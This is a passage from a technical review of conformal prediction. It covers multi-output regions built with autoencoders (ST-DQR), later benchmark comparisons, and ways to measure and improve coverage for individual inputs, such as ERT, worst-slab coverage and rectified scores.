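When Feldman and colleagues gave the second term of the loss more weight, the codes became closer to normal but the reconstructions got worse. Adding components also involves a trade-off, because it improves the reconstruction but lowers DQR's coverage, as the table shows. They used three components in the main experiments.

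### What an ideal autoencoder would guarantee

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the outcomes have a continuous distribution at each input, that the encoder and decoder are continuous functions, and that decoded codes have the same distribution as the real outcomes at each $x$. The decoded region then contains only possible outcomes. Because the decoder is continuous, if it sent some code to an impossible outcome, it would send nearby codes to impossible outcomes too. Those codes have a positive probability under a normal distribution, so the distribution of decoded outcomes would not match that of the real ones.

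An empty region would also satisfy Theorem 1, so Feldman and colleagues added a lower bound on coverage, Proposition 3, which makes the same assumptions about the autoencoder. If the region of codes has coverage $1-\beta$ at input $x$, the decoded region has coverage of at least $1-\beta$ at that $x$, because every code in the original region decodes to an outcome in the decoded region. Coverage can rise, since codes outside the original region may also decode to outcomes in the decoded region.

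Proposition 3 applies to each input separately, so an ideal autoencoder combined with correct regions in the space of codes would give conditional coverage. A trained autoencoder only approximates the ideal, and for some data no ideal autoencoder exists. If the outcomes at some $x$ form two separate clusters, no continuous decoder can reproduce their distribution exactly, because it maps the connected space of codes to a connected set of outcomes.

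### Growing or shrinking the region

The calibration step does not rely on any of these assumptions. It first places a ball around each decoded point, with radius $\gamma_{init}$ equal to the 90th percentile of the distances between neighbouring points. The balls form the base region. The method then counts how many of the $m$ calibration outcomes fall inside their base regions.

- If the share is $1-\alpha$ or less, the region has to grow. The score of each calibration case is the distance from its outcome to the nearest decoded point, and the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$ becomes the new radius for every ball.
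- If the share is above $1-\alpha$, the region has to shrink. The score is now the distance from the outcome to the nearest point outside the base region. The score with rank $\lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor$, counting from the smallest, sets how far from the outside a point must be to stay in the region.

Using smaller balls in the second case would break the region into separate dots, so the method trims the region from the edge instead. When the method grows the region, the larger balls can extend past the possible outcomes, so Theorem 1 no longer applies to the calibrated region.

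Theorem 2 gives the calibrated region the same guarantee as CQR. Its marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ if the data points are exchangeable, and the same upper bound holds if no two distances tie. The proof covers the growing case as if it had been fixed in advance, and the other case is described only as similar. But the method uses the calibration outcomes to choose between the two cases. Each rule might miss 10% of outcomes when used every time, yet a choice that depends on the data could in principle favour each rule when it does worse. Adding the two miss rates guarantees only 80% coverage.

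A stronger argument is possible if the growing and shrinking regions belong to one family, in which each region contains all the smaller ones. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) give the general construction in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity*, where an outcome's score is the size at which the region first contains it. For ST-DQR, this score would be negative inside the base region and positive outside, like the score in CQR. The usual ranking argument would then cover both cases, because the sign of the selected score would determine whether to grow or shrink the region.

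If $\gamma_{init}$ is the same for every input, this single score gives the same regions as Feldman and colleagues' two rules, except in a rounding case where their shrinking rule returns the whole space. However, they define $\gamma_{init}$ from each input's decoded points, so the common radius in the growing case can be smaller than the base radius for some inputs. The two rules are then not exactly consistent, which leaves a gap in the proof. Adding the same amount to each input's base radius would close the gap. The gap had no visible effect in the experiments, where average coverage was between 89.6% and 90.2% for all the calibrated methods.

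### How much smaller the regions were

With average coverage equal, Feldman and colleagues compared the sizes of their regions with those of the rectangle and of DQR with neural networks, both calibrated to 90% coverage. They measured size by counting grid cells and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

The largest differences came from simulated V-shaped data. With two outcomes that depended nonlinearly on one feature, the other methods' regions were about three times as large as ST-DQR's. With four outcomes and ten features, the rectangle was 184 times as large as ST-DQR's region, and the DQR region was 441 times as large. With four outcomes and one feature, the factors were 72 and 217. The DQR region was larger than the rectangle in these cases because DQR's coverage before calibration was so low that calibration had to enlarge its regions drastically.

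The factors for four outcomes result largely from the design of the simulation. For a given input, all four outcomes are smooth functions of the same three random numbers, so the possible outcomes have zero volume in four dimensions. A good region can therefore be any number of times smaller than a rectangle. An autoencoder with three components is also well suited to outcomes that depend on three numbers.

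The differences were much smaller on six real data sets. Each originally had one outcome, and Feldman and colleagues used one of the features as the second. They chose features strongly correlated with the first outcome but hard to predict from the other features. In the house data, for example, the two outcomes are a house's price and its latitude, and in the medical data they are a person's use of health services and a rating of the person's feelings.

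| Data set | ST-DQR (cells) | Rectangle (cells) | DQR (cells) | Rectangle ÷ ST-DQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 333 | 407 | 407 | 1.2 |
| House | 361 | 421 | 414 | 1.2 |
| Blog | 139 | 215 | 252 | 1.6 |
| Medical 19 | 189 | 418 | 409 | 2.2 |
| Medical 20 | 191 | 433 | 421 | 2.3 |
| Medical 21 | 197 | 431 | 435 | 2.2 |

The gain on the house data depended on the number of components in the code. Using one component instead of three shrank ST-DQR's regions from 361 cells to 268, and the rectangle was then 1.6 times their size. Feldman and colleagues recommend choosing the number of components by cross-validation.

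A third competing method, vector quantile regression (VQR), can also produce non-convex regions. It describes the outcomes as a function of a random point in a cube with one dimension per outcome, and requires this function to be monotone in a sense that extends the monotonicity of the ordinary quantile function. The version in the experiments assumed a linear relation between features and outcomes and needed too much memory for the full real data sets. With the features compressed to ten dimensions, its regions were 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as ST-DQR's on the bio, house and blog data but only 6% to 10% larger on the medical panels. For two of the three panels, that difference is close to one standard error.

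Romano later helped remove both of VQR's limitations. In *Fast Nonlinear Vector Quantile Regression*, Rosenberg, Vedula and colleagues (2022) extended VQR to nonlinear relations, which improved substantially on the linear version, and added a step that makes the estimated functions monotone. Their solvers use graphics processors and handle millions of samples. The comparison with ST-DQR therefore tested the older, linear VQR, and VQR's estimates would still need calibration to guarantee average coverage.

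### Coverage for different inputs

Theorem 2 guarantees only marginal coverage, so tests are needed to show how evenly ST-DQR covers different inputs. In simulations with two outcomes and 10,000 cases, its coverage stayed closer to 90% across inputs than that of the other methods. Its conditional coverage was poor with small samples, plausibly because it has to learn an autoencoder before it can estimate any quantiles, but it overtook the other methods as the samples grew.

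For the real data, Feldman and colleagues divided each test set into three clusters of similar inputs and averaged the absolute differences between each cluster's coverage and 90%. ST-DQR had the smallest average difference on all six data sets. However, the test is coarse because each cluster contained at least 20% of the cases, so a cluster's average could hide low coverage in a small group.

They left extending OQR to several outcomes for future work. The reasoning behind OQR would still apply with a region's volume in place of an interval's length. If coverage is correct at every input, volume cannot help predict whether a region covers the outcome. Training would be harder, because an interval's length is just its upper endpoint minus its lower one, while the volume of a decoded region has no simple formula.

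### A larger comparison in 2025

In *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025), Dheur, Fontana and colleagues tested nine methods on 13 data sets with 2 to 16 outcomes, including the six data sets from Feldman and colleagues. All nine methods reached the 80% coverage target on average, but ST-DQR was one of the four whose coverage varied most across inputs.

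Dheur and colleagues tested a modified version of the method. They replaced the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, a network that can be inverted exactly, so that all the methods they compared had the same underlying model. They also dropped DQR and instead kept the 80% of sampled codes closest to the origin. Feldman and colleagues had suggested both changes as future work. The calibration step stayed the same.

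The table gives worst-slab coverage for data sets with more than two outcomes, except rf2, which had the same results as rf1. Each slab held at least 20% of the cases used to find it, and its coverage was measured on separate cases. The rectangles come from applying CQR to each outcome with one shared correction.

| Data set | Outcomes | ST-DQR variant | Rectangles | L-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 4 | 67.7% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
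| Rf1 | 8 | 56.6% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Scm20d | 16 | 62.0% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Scm1d | 16 | 50.2% | 63.6% | 73.1% |

Dheur and colleagues attribute the uneven coverage to the balls. Their version placed balls around a limited number of samples and used one radius for all inputs, which caps the total volume of any region. Where outcomes vary widely, even the largest region may still be too small. Plassier and colleagues describe the same weakness in a related method that uses balls of equal radius. That method covers too much where outcomes vary little and too little where they vary widely. CQR's single correction has a similar effect on intervals. The original ST-DQR may suffer less, because it decodes a grid of up to 42,875 points for a three-component code, whereas Dheur and colleagues drew 100 samples. Their study did not include the original, so it cannot confirm this.

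A small average region size can also be misleading. On Feldman and colleagues' six data sets, the variant's regions were 1.6 to 4.5 times smaller than the rectangles on average, but its median region was larger than the median rectangle on all three medical panels. A few very unpredictable inputs can dominate the average, and a method can keep the average low by giving those inputs regions that are too small. Feldman and colleagues also compared average sizes at equal marginal coverage, so part of ST-DQR's advantage could have come from such undersized regions, although their cluster results suggest otherwise.

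The last column of the table shows latent-based conformal prediction (L-CP), a method inspired by ST-DQR that calibrates before decoding. The score of a calibration case is the distance of its code from the origin. To get the region for a new input, L-CP decodes a ball around the origin whose radius is the selected score. A ball of fixed radius in the space of codes becomes a larger region where the model predicts more variable outcomes. With a perfect model and unlimited calibration data, L-CP has the correct coverage at every input. Calibration and testing on the households data took 0.1 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for the ST-DQR variant. L-CP's regions are always connected, so when the outcomes form two separate clusters, they include the gap between them.

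## 2022 to 2026: testing whether coverage holds for each input

Other researchers soon judged their own methods by the correlation and HSIC between interval length and coverage, as in the comparison with CQR in *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*. Both measures rely on Proposition 1 of the OQR paper, which states that length and coverage are independent if coverage is correct at every input. The converse is false, because length and coverage can also be independent when coverage is wrong at every input.

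### Uneven coverage that both measures miss

Suppose a clinic has two equally common kinds of patient, and every interval is 10 mmHg long. The intervals cover 95% of outcomes for one kind and 85% for the other, so average coverage is 90%. Because the length never changes, it cannot help predict coverage, and both measures are zero. (Strictly, a correlation with a constant is undefined, but in practice it counts as zero.)

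The same problem can occur when intervals differ in length. The measures compare average coverage between lengths, so overcoverage and undercoverage can cancel out among inputs whose intervals have the same length.

Constant-length intervals are also common in practice. Split conformal prediction with a model of the mean always produces them, so the method that CQR improved on gets a perfect score from both measures. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. Each case had eight features, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and only the first affected the outcome. The outcome was normally distributed with mean zero, and its standard deviation rose from 0.5 at the centre of the first feature's range to 2.5 at the edges. They calibrated a constant-length interval on 3,000 cases for 90% coverage. Such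 an interval covers almost every outcome at the centre but only about two thirds at the edges.

On 1,500 test cases, the correlation and HSIC were both 0.000. The true average distance between coverage and the target was 9.8 percentage points.

### Predicting which cases an interval covers

Braun and colleagues proposed a measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), that uses all the features instead of the interval's length. They recommend the $L_1$-ERT version, which estimates the average distance between coverage and the target.

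1. For each test case, record the coverage indicator $V$ (1 or 0).
2. Divide the test cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict the probability of coverage from the features, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat this until every case has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
3. If the prediction is above 90%, the case scores 0.1 when the interval covers the outcome and −0.9 when it misses. If the prediction is below 90%, the case scores −0.1 for coverage and 0.9 for a miss.
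4. Average the scores.

As a formula, with $h(X_i)$ for the prediction and $m$ test cases, this is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ERT}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \operatorname{sgn}\big(h(X_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(V_i-(1-\alpha)\big).$$

In the clinic example, where coverage is 95% for the first kind of patient and 85% for the second, a classifier that can tell the two kinds apart scores an average of $0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.05$ for the first kind and $0.15 \times 0.9 - 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for the second. The ERT is therefore 0.05, which equals the average distance between each patient's coverage and 90%.

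A classifier that puts a patient on the wrong side of 90% scores −0.05 instead. In general, the expected score at an input is the distance between coverage and the target if the classifier puts the input on the right side, and minus that distance otherwise. A poor classifier can therefore lower the expected ERT but never raise it above the true average distance, so the expected ERT is a lower bound on that distance. An estimate from a finite test set can still be too high by chance.

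An ERT clearly above zero shows that conditional coverage fails. A value near zero is weaker evidence that it holds, because the classifier may have missed a pattern. In a comparison on eight data sets, a fast method based on decision trees recovered on average 69% of the highest $L_1$-ERT that any classifier found, while dividing the inputs into clusters recovered 34%.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* also trains a classifier to predict coverage, but its index averages the distance between the predictions and the target coverage, so prediction errors can inflate it. If coverage equals the 90% target everywhere and the predictions alternate between 88% and 92%, the index is 0.02, but the expected ERT is zero. The method limits such errors by recalibrating the classifier's probabilities and averaging over five random splits of the data.

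### False alarms from worst-slab coverage

Braun and colleagues also tested intervals between the true quantiles, which have correct coverage at every input. The table compares the measures on both kinds of interval.

| Measure | Constant length | True quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance | 0.098 | 0 |
| $L_1$-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Correlation | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC | 0.000 | 0.000 |
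| Average gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

Worst-slab coverage detected the failure of the constant-length intervals, but it also indicated an 11-point shortfall where none existed. Each slab had to contain at least 150 test cases, 10% of the total. With 90% coverage, the observed rate in a single slab of 150 has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A search over many slabs picks the one with the lowest observed coverage, which is often several standard errors too low. The problem grows with the number of features, and in this simulation it persisted even with 50,000 test cases.

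The 2021 experiments on OQR probably avoided this bias by measuring the slab's coverage on cases not used to find it. In their low-noise simulation, the gap between worst-slab and average coverage was at most 2.5 points, whereas a biased search over 50 features would normally give a much larger one. The false alarms are therefore not a strong reason to dismiss OQR's improvements on six data sets. However, a search that uses separate cases can select a slab because of noise and miss a real failure elsewhere, as may have happened with the minority group in that simulation.

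In Braun and colleagues' simulation, the average coverage gap across clusters was almost the same whether coverage was badly uneven or perfect. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of even coverage, particularly when there are many features. The evidence that ST-DQR's coverage is even on real data came from the same kind of measure, so the cluster result also weakens that evidence.

### What the counterexample means for OQR

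The simulation shows that correlation and HSIC are not enough on their own to establish conditional coverage. This is a weaker argument against using them as a training penalty, because OQR also minimizes the quantile loss, which favours intervals whose length follows the spread of the outcomes.

In this simulation, the correct intervals are 1.6 units long at the centre and 8.2 at the edges. The best constant-length interval is about 4.8 units long, and its expected quantile loss is roughly a fifth higher than that of the correct intervals. The penalty is zero for both kinds of interval, so the OQR objective is lower for the correct ones.

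The penalty still cannot correct errors that are unrelated to length. Suppose a network gives two kinds of patient equally long intervals but places the interval too low for only one kind. Only the quantile loss then pushes the network to fix the mistake. A model can also reduce the penalty without making coverage more even, as may have happened on the naval data.

### Guarantees for a chosen class of groups

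A more general condition shows what OQR leaves out. Coverage is correct at almost every input exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(V-(1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the input. If $f$ is always 1, the condition requires correct average coverage. If $f$ is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, it requires correct coverage for patients under 25. If $f$ is the interval's length and average coverage is correct, it requires zero correlation between length and coverage. The correlation penalty thus addresses one function, and the HSIC penalty addresses functions of length. Neither addresses the other functions of the input.

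No method can usefully guarantee the condition for every $f$ with finite data, so Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès (2025) let the user choose a class of functions for which it should hold. As *Conformal Prediction Assessment* explains, their method fits a quantile regression to the conformity scores and gives finite-sample guarantees for the chosen groups or shifts in the population. The correction varies with the input, whereas CQR applies a single correction to all inputs. If the class contains only constants, the condition reduces to average coverage.

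The groups can overlap, but as with equalized coverage, a subgroup gets its own guarantee only if the user adds it. A function can also represent a shift by giving more weight to patients who may become more common.

Larger classes require more calibration data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the expected worst coverage error over a class built from $d$ functions, using $n$ calibration cases. The bound's main term is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many functions require four times as many cases to keep it the same. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that split conformal methods can also achieve approximate guarantees of this kind with high probability over the calibration set, which matters because a user usually has only one.

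### Rectified conformity scores

*Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large the correction should be at each input, without a list of groups. The method can start from any conformity score, such as CQR's.

1. Divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. On one part, use quantile regression to estimate the 90% quantile of the score at each input. Call the estimate $\hat\tau(x)$.
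3. On the other part, subtract $\hat\tau(x)$ from each score.
4. Apply the usual conformal calibration to these rectified scores.

In the earlier example of CQR's uniform correction, the score's 90% quantile is 0 in the larger group, which needed no correction, and 8 in the smaller group. If $\hat\tau(x)$ matches these values, the rectified score's 90% quantile is 0 in both groups, so a single calibration step works for both.

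The average guarantee holds even if $\hat\tau(x)$ is badly wrong, but conditional coverage depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate at some input is actually the 80% quantile of the score, the theorem's lower bound on coverage at that input is about 80%, minus a term that vanishes as the calibration set grows.

Plassier and colleagues tested this by mixing noise into the correct quantile. Average coverage remained valid at every noise level, but coverage in the worst-covered tenth of the inputs fell from 90% with no noise to 84% when noise made up a third of the estimate, 75% at two thirds and 59% when the estimate was pure noise.

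On real data sets with several outcomes, rectification raised worst-slab coverage for all three scores they tried. They also measured coverage errors over a partition of the inputs. Both measures have the weaknesses that Braun and colleagues found, but a consistent improvement at the same calibration budget is more persuasive than a single worst-slab value.

### The cost in interval length

Braun and colleagues used $L_1$-ERT to compare 13 methods on 12 data sets with a 90% target. For the six data sets with a single outcome, the table gives the estimated average distance from 90% in percentage points, with the average interval length in brackets. The last column shows results for a method that divides prediction errors by an estimate of their local spread before calibration.

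| Data set | Constant length | CQR | Scaled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ailerons | 4.6 (1.39) | 5.0 (1.50) | 1.8 (1.35) |
| Bank8FM | 9.8 (0.81) | 5.3 (0.80) | 1.4 (0.91) |
| Cpu-act | 9.6 (1.14) | 5.6 (1.07) | 3.7 (1.13) |
| House-8L | 5.8 (1.63) | 5.3 (1.64) | 2.2 (1.62) |
| Miami | 8.4 (0.98) | 6.6 (0.89) | 3.3 (0.87) |
| Sulfur | 5.3 (1.49) | 4.7 (1.36) | 4.7 (1.43) |

CQR did better than constant-length intervals on five of the six data sets, but its average error was still about five points or more on each, which left plenty of room for a method like OQR to help. Scaling the errors worked better than CQR on five data sets and about as well on sulfur.

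Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often requires larger prediction sets. On House-8L, the method with the lowest error, 2.0 points, had intervals 30% longer than those of the method with the shortest intervals, whose error was 4.0 points. But on three data sets in the table, the scaled errors gave both more even coverage and slightly shorter intervals than CQR.

The benchmark did not include OQR, rectified scores or the method of Gibbs and colleagues, so it cannot show whether OQR's longer intervals have more even coverage by this stricter measure. It did include the modified version of ST-DQR that Dheur and colleagues had tested. This version had the second-lowest error on Bank8FM, which has one outcome, but the highest error of all 13 methods (12.1 points) on rf1, which has eight. This supports Dheur and colleagues' finding that its coverage can be very uneven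 when there are many outcomes.

### What average coverage implies about individual inputs

An average guarantee does limit how many inputs can have very poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives the limit from Markov's inequality. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}_X\big(p(X) \ge 1-\alpha/\delta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

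where $p(X)$ is the coverage at input $X$, averaged over possible calibration sets.

When average coverage is 90%, at most 20% of inputs can have intervals that miss half the time or more. If $s$ is the share of such inputs, they contribute at least $0.5s$ to the average miss rate. That rate is at most 10%, so $0.5s \le 0.1$ and $s \le 0.2$. The share can reach 20%, since coverage of 50% for a fifth of the inputs and 100% for the rest averages 90%.

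The bound guarantees nothing for the worst-covered 10% of inputs, so it is consistent with the fact that coverage cannot be guaranteed for every input.

A second bound, from Cantelli's inequality, uses the variance of coverage across inputs. If average coverage is 90% and its standard deviation across inputs is 10 points, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 70% or more. Markov's inequality guarantees that coverage for only 50% of inputs. Colombo therefore proposes the variance as a measure of conditional coverage.

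The variance is hard to estimate, however. Colombo estimates coverage at an input from its nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours is the logarithm of the sample size, rounded down, which is five for 250 cases. Even if coverage were exactly 95% at every input, averages of five coverage indicators would have a variance of about 0.0095. On the Communities and Crime data, with a 95% target, the estimated variances were between 0.007 and 0.010 for all four methods. Noise alone could produce values this small, so they are weak evidence of which method has more even coverage.

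### Where the remaining error comes from

*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds the coverage error at an input by the sum of three terms. The first comes from errors in the learned score, the second from the limited size of the calibration set, and the third from the mismatch between the correction required at that input and the correction that calibration provides on average.

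The mismatch can remain even with perfect training and unlimited calibration data. In Braun and colleagues' simulation, the constant-length intervals were already centred on the true mean, so learning the mean better could not have helped.

For CQR, the mismatch term is zero because, if the fitted quantiles are exact, the score's 90% quantile is zero at every input. The remaining terms are the error in the fitted quantiles and a calibration error of order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same reasoning applies to conformalized OQR, which uses the same score and calibration step. Its penalty can improve this bound only by making the fitted quantiles more accurate.

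Min and colleagues bound the coverage error of Gibbs and colleagues' method, averaged across inputs. One term in the bound depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the correct correction. Another is of order $(d/n)^{1/3}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving that term takes eight times as many calibration cases. Adding functions can reduce the first term but increases the second.

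These results require independent cases and assumptions about the distribution of the scores, and the bounds contain unknown constants. The results show how the error should shrink as data accumulate, but a user cannot work out from them how far coverage is from 90% for a particular patient.

### Romano's papers from 2024 to 2026

Romano's more recent work has concentrated on other ways predictions can become unreliable. ML Anthology's *Romano, Yaniv* lists ten papers from 2024 to 2026, and none has conditional coverage in its title. Their subjects include incorrect labels, contaminated reference data, survival times, synthetic data and models that must adapt to changing conditions. Feldman, Bates and Romano published together again in 2026, on conformal prediction with corrupted labels. The list indicates a change of emphasis, but Romano may still be working on conditional coverage, because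 the list excludes preprints and a paper can address the topic without naming it in the title.
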